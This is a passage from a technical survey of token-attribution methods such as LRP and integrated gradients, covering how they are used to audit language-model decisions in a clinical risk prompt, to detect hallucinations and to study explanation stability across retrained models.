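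| Benchmark and model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFEval, 32B | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| IFBench, 7B | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

IFEval and IFBench both test instruction following. On both, DPO lowered the scores slightly and RLVR raised them by far more. Repeated runs of IFEval had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so the 7B model's 12.3-point gain is much too large to be noise. When Ettinger and colleagues continued RLVR on the 32B model, its IFEval score rose further, to 93.8.

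Both sets of results can be correct, because Tan and colleagues followed a fixed group of early errors, while the benchmark score covers every prompt. DPO could have corrected old errors while causing new ones, and RLVR could have helped mostly with prompts outside the group. The results may also differ because Ettinger and colleagues let the model reason at length before it answered, whereas Tan and colleagues describe switching thinking off for IFEval. If RLVR taught the model to check its instructions while reasoning, a comparison without that reasoning would miss much of the gain.

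Tan and colleagues propose using attribution scores to monitor training. Anyone comparing the last two stages by these scores would have credited DPO with an improvement in instruction following and overlooked most of what RLVR achieved. Useful monitoring would need scores from a fresh sample of errors at each stage and from prompts that the model already answered correctly.

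## Using token scores to audit a model's decision

Token scores can help with an audit when the suspicion concerns particular words in the input. Each suspicion below predicts a pattern in the map, but the pattern alone doesn't settle the matter:

| Suspicion | Pattern that would support it | Why the map isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a forbidden attribute, such as sex | A large score for "female" | A score near zero proves little if "6 prior pregnancies" gives the same information |
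| The model ignored an instruction | A score near zero for the whole instruction | The method may have missed the instruction's effect |
| The model didn't use the retrieved document | A low total for the document | The document may have shaped earlier words of the answer |
| An irrelevant phrase affected the decision | A large score for the phrase | The phrase may be acting as an attention sink |

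A map of token scores covers one decision about one input. To find out whether a hiring model treats women worse than men, an auditor has to compare its decisions across many applicants. Maps can help the auditor choose which words to vary in that comparison.

### An audit from start to finish

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asks the model to classify a patient's risk of developing diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW. The patient is a 50-year-old woman with 6 prior pregnancies, a glucose level of 148 mg/dL and a body mass index of 33.6. One version of the prompt adds that missing a patient who will develop diabetes is 20 times as costly as flagging one who won't. An auditor could ask whether the model took this sentence into account.

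The auditor first fixes the decision position and the tokens to compare. The position is the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its first output token. That token could be "HIGH", "High" or "high", with or without a space in front. Liu, Ding and colleagues therefore treated these six variants as one family, $H$, and did the same for LOW, $L$. The log-odds between the families are

$$S = \ln \sum_{v \in H} e^{\ell_v} - \ln \sum_{v \in L} e^{\ell_v}.$$

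The two families together held at least 98% of the probability in every run, so other answers hardly mattered. Fixing the families in advance keeps the auditor from trying several pairs and reporting the one with the most striking map.

To explain $S$ with LRP, the backward pass starts from each HIGH token's share of its family's probability, $\pi_v$, and from minus each LOW token's share. The result is a weighted average of the maps for the HIGH tokens minus a weighted average of the maps for the LOW tokens. These scores distribute a slightly different quantity from $S$:

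$$\sum_{v \in H} \pi_v \ell_v - \sum_{v \in L} \pi_v \ell_v = S - E_H + E_L, \qquad E = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v.$$

The entropy $E$ ranges from 0, if the model always uses the same spelling, to $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$, if it spreads the probability evenly over all six. The auditor should record this difference separately, because it isn't relevance lost in the network.

Next comes the map. The following invented scores add up the tokens in each part of the prompt, for a case where the model always uses one spelling and $S$ is 1.6:

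| Part of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.9 |
| Body mass index | 0.4 |
| Other patient data | 0.1 |
| Cost sentence | 0.6 |
| Other instructions | −0.3 |
| Template and special tokens | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.3 |

The cost sentence supports HIGH, as it should when missed patients are the costlier error. But there is a less flattering explanation, that a large number anywhere in the sentence makes HIGH more likely. Both explanations fit this map, so the auditor needs prompts for which they predict different results. One way is to replace 20 with 2, and then to make the same replacement in a sentence that says false alarms are the costlier error. These log-odds are also invented:

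| Costlier error | 2 times | 20 times | Change | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed patient | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 | Up |
| False alarm | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Down |

The first row agrees with the map. The second row shows that the model reacted to the number itself rather than to what it described, since a higher cost for false alarms should have made HIGH less likely. An auditor who used only the map would have concluded that the model followed the instruction.

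The same approach works for patient data. This prompt gives the patient's insulin as "not measured", so the auditor can replace the glucose value with those words too. The text still reads naturally, whereas deleting the value would leave a unit with no number.

The auditor then repeats the test with paraphrases of the suspect sentence and with other contrasts. For example, the prompt always mentions HIGH before LOW, which might favour one of them. Reversing the order or asking for "yes" or "no" instead would show whether the conclusion depends on the answer format.

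The final report should include every prompt the auditor tried, the raw log-odds, the total of the scores and the parts left out of the map. In the invented map, 0.3 of the 1.6 is missing and the template accounts for −0.4. The template can also contain irrelevant text that might affect the decision. The study's example prompt includes a knowledge cut-off of December 2023 and the date 26 July 2024. Neither is relevant to diabetes, but a map that leaves out the template would hide any influence they had.

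### The clinical study

Liu, Ding and colleagues ran this replacement test on 768 patients from the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, with two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 (7B and 32B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B). They worded the cost sentence in three ways, which gave 12 combinations of model and wording. Only two of these moved in the correct direction on both sides when the cost ratio rose from 2 to 20:

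| Model, original wording | Missed patients costlier | Patients moving correctly | False alarms costlier | Patients moving correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.713 | 99.9% | −0.244 | 78.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +0.459 | 94.4% | −0.672 | 85.8% |

Both larger models failed with both paraphrases, one of which described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". These models would have passed an audit that used only the original sentence. The two smaller models failed with every wording.

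The study also includes token maps, but they use ordinary gradient times input on the hidden states, not LRP. The published figure shows maps for one patient at three layers of Llama-3.1-70B, with and without a sentence that gives the two errors equal weight. In the first layer, the influential tokens included "glucose", "148", "pregnancies" and "pedigree". In the last layer, hardly any token had a score.

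The last layer is blank because only the last position feeds the output, and the figure leaves out that position, which belongs to the chat template. The blank layer is therefore not evidence about this model in particular.

When the prompt included the equal-cost sentence, "148" and "diabetes" shifted from supporting HIGH towards supporting LOW. A raised glucose value would be odd evidence of low risk. The shift might be real, or it might come from the known failures of plain gradients at attention and normalisation layers. Replacing "148" with "not measured" in both prompts would help distinguish these explanations. Liu, Ding and colleagues describe the maps as illustrative and not as a statistical test, although their discussion mentions a pattern across all patients.

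The study's other results show where a model sets the threshold between HIGH and LOW, which a map of a single decision can't. Without a cost sentence, the four models answered HIGH for 51% to 72% of the patients who did not have diabetes. Whether that is too many depends on how serious each kind of error is, and dividing one patient's log-odds among words can't settle that. This lean towards HIGH also makes the equal-cost result harder to interpret. The equal-cost sentence lowered the log-odds in all four models, by a median of 1.125 in Llama-3.1-70B, which may be a correct response if the model had been treating missed patients as the worse error.

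A model can have information without using it. A linear classifier could tell from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B which error was costlier, and it made no mistakes in the first 30 layers. Part of this success is trivial, because the prompts contained different words. But the costs remained readable in deeper layers too, even though the output followed them correctly only when the prompt used the original wording.

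### Relevance and hallucinations

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Low relevance from the documents to the answer could be a sign that the answer contains a claim they don't support. *LRP4RAG* (2024) builds a detector on this idea. Its simplest version rescales the relevance to between 0 and 1, averages it over tokens and applies a threshold. Other versions pass the relevance to a trained classifier or to a language model.

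Detection worked less well on Llama-13B than on Llama-7B. The paper attributes this to more capable models producing better-disguised errors, but a comparison of two models can't rule out that the relevance scores were less accurate for the larger one. Any detector based on these scores can also miss errors where a model relies heavily on a document but misreads it, because the document still receives high relevance. Rescaling the scores to positive values also removes their sign, so a passage that contradicted the answer may appear to support it.

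Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, go further and use relevance to change the output. They study models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Their method, LIME, computes AttnLRP scores while the model writes. Before each new token, it adjusts the keys and values in a few small steps to reduce

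$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \ln \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda D.$$

Here $P$ is the set of image or audio tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in relevance count. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image or audio. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities. LIME leaves the model's weights unchanged and discards the adjustments after each token.

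LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9% on one set of photographs in POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. When the model described pictures freely, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. Two Qwen models, however, mentioned fewer invented objects and more real ones.

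For an auditor, the control experiments matter more than the benchmark gains, because they test whether the output depends on which tokens receive relevance:

| Change in relevance (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Raised for all image tokens | 90.44% |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Raised for the part showing the object | 92.12% |
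| Lowered for the part showing the object | 79.82% |

We would expect this order if AttnLRP correctly identified the model's use of the image. But the random control is hard to interpret. It used as many tokens as the image has, drawn at random from the image and text together. An image usually takes up far more tokens than a short question, so most of the random tokens would have been image tokens, yet accuracy hardly changed.

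Allouche and Keshet's description of the test also conflicts with their results. They say it used only questions about objects that were present, where the right answer is always "yes". On such a test, the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, can't be lower than the accuracy, but it is lower in every row they report. If the test did contain only such questions, a general tendency to say "yes" would have raised accuracy. This tendency can't explain the whole effect, since accuracy also rose on the full benchmark, which includes absent objects.

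The controls vary the tokens but all use the same measure. Running the same optimisation on attention weights would show whether LRP contributes anything that attention doesn't. LIME also explains the logit of a single token, so its success doesn't test contrastive scores.

### Decisions that take more than one token

The diabetes prompt makes the model give its decision in a single token. Most answers are longer, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for such answers have no definite meaning until the analyst states five things: the number to explain, what stays fixed, which output the number belongs to, how the model generates text, and which tokens may receive a score.

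Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". In a map for "noir", the words "Le chien est" can receive high scores because they make an adjective likely. A reader might conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered, although the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. A reader could easily make the same mistake with a false claim in a summary, where high scores for the model's own preceding words don't rule out the source document as the origin of the claim.

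Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 short factual questions and found that the model's own words received 29% of the absolute scores, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and the chat template 36%. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens were different.

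The last result doesn't carry over to LRP. Excluding some tokens changes the path that integrated gradients follows. LRP follows no path, so excluding the model's own words from the map leaves all the other scores as they were. Likewise, Nguyen found a rank correlation of only 0.47 between maps of a token's probability and of its log-probability. With the gradient-based form of LRP, the two maps would differ only by a constant factor, because

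$$\nabla p = p\, \nabla \ln p.$$

The choice between explaining a logit and explaining a log-probability does affect LRP, so an auditor still has to fix it in advance.

One influence is missing from any map of a single token. The prompt may have led the model to write "In the land of", and those words may then have led to the comma. The map for the comma treats the earlier words as given and doesn't show why the model chose them. An auditor can make a separate map for each earlier choice, or explain the whole answer $Y = y_1, \dots, y_T$ through

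$$\ln p(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with scores only for the prompt $x$. Subtracting the same sum for an alternative answer turns this into a contrast between two complete answers. It requires a run for each answer, and long answers can hide a decisive word among many routine ones.

Reasoning traces make the problem worse. If a model writes "so the risk is high" and then answers HIGH, the map for HIGH may assign most of the relevance to that sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats attribution to earlier reasoning as a separate task, called thought attribution, alongside attribution to the supplied context, and allows whole sentences to be scored. With token scores, an auditor could find the first point in the trace where HIGH becomes clearly more likely than LOW and explain the choice made there. A more direct check is to generate many traces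 with and without the suspect words and compare how often each set ends in HIGH. This test needs no map and includes every effect the words have through the reasoning.

### Maps that change when the model is retrained

Two models can make the same decision equally well and still have different maps of token scores. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the output layer and which neurons were switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

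Bogaert and colleagues compared LRP maps from different copies of a model that gave the same answer on two short news texts. The correlation, which would be 1 for identical maps, was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Selecting copies with nearly equal accuracy made little difference. In one example, two copies emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised political nouns such as "gouvernement". Bogaert and colleagues point out that in a legal decision, a person could receive one plausible explanation when an equally good copy of the model would have supplied another.

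The correlations come from only two texts and an older version of LRP, so they don't show how much AttnLRP maps would vary. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) extends the design to English, using RoBERTa and again 200 copies per dataset.

Different maps could mean that the copies use different words, or that the method reacts to differences that don't affect the decision. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper on medical images, argues that a single attribution method can't distinguish the two. It would help to replace the same word in each copy's input and compare the effects on the decision. If the effects differ as much as the scores do, the copies use different words, but if only the scores differ, the difference comes from the method.

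Some disagreement is unavoidable when words carry the same information. In the diabetes prompt, one copy of the model might rely mostly on "female" and another on "pregnancies". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to every model, the same for every model and free of ties. If one model relies more on the first feature and another on the second, a faithful ranking must order them differently for each model. The remedy is to allow ties. For an auditor, this means adding up the scores of words that carry the same information and not reading much into their order.

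Retraining is less of a problem when auditing a past decision, because the auditor can examine the version of the model that made it. The conclusion does not carry over when the provider updates the model, so the auditor has to keep the prompts and rerun the tests.

### Access to weights and larger models

LRP needs the model's weights and internal values, so the developer of a closed model can compute a map, but an outside auditor who sees only the output can't. A map from a similar open model is a poor substitute, because maps can vary considerably even between copies of a model trained on the same data.

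An auditor can run the replacement tests without the model's weights. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens, the auditor can calculate the log-odds from them. Otherwise, the auditor can estimate the log-odds by repeated sampling. For the diabetes prompt, a map would save little work, since replacing each of the eight patient values takes only eight extra runs. A map would be more useful for a long retrieved document with hundreds of passages that might have affected the decision. The developer could use the map to select passages for an outside auditor to test by replacement.

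Most of the evidence comes from small models. Allouche and Keshet used models built around language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and CamemBERT has 110 million. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the larger Mixtral 8x7B, but not on audits or errors. The clinical maps come from a 70-billion-parameter model, but they show one patient and use plain gradients. The replacement tests in the same study suggest that size alone won't make audits unnecessary, because the 70B model's response to costs still depended on the wording.

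Many large models, like Mixtral, route each token through a few expert MLPs. Token scores work poorly on these models because a small change in the input can change which experts are selected. Nguyen found that when the model reselected its experts at every step of the integrated gradients path, the sum of the scores differed from the correct total by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. Holding the selection fixed reduced the error to 17%.

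LRP avoids this error because it uses only the real input and the experts selected for it. For the same reason, it can't measure the full effect of a word that influenced the decision by changing which experts the model used. If a suspect word has a low score in such a model, the auditor should replace the word and measure the log-odds again before ruling it out.
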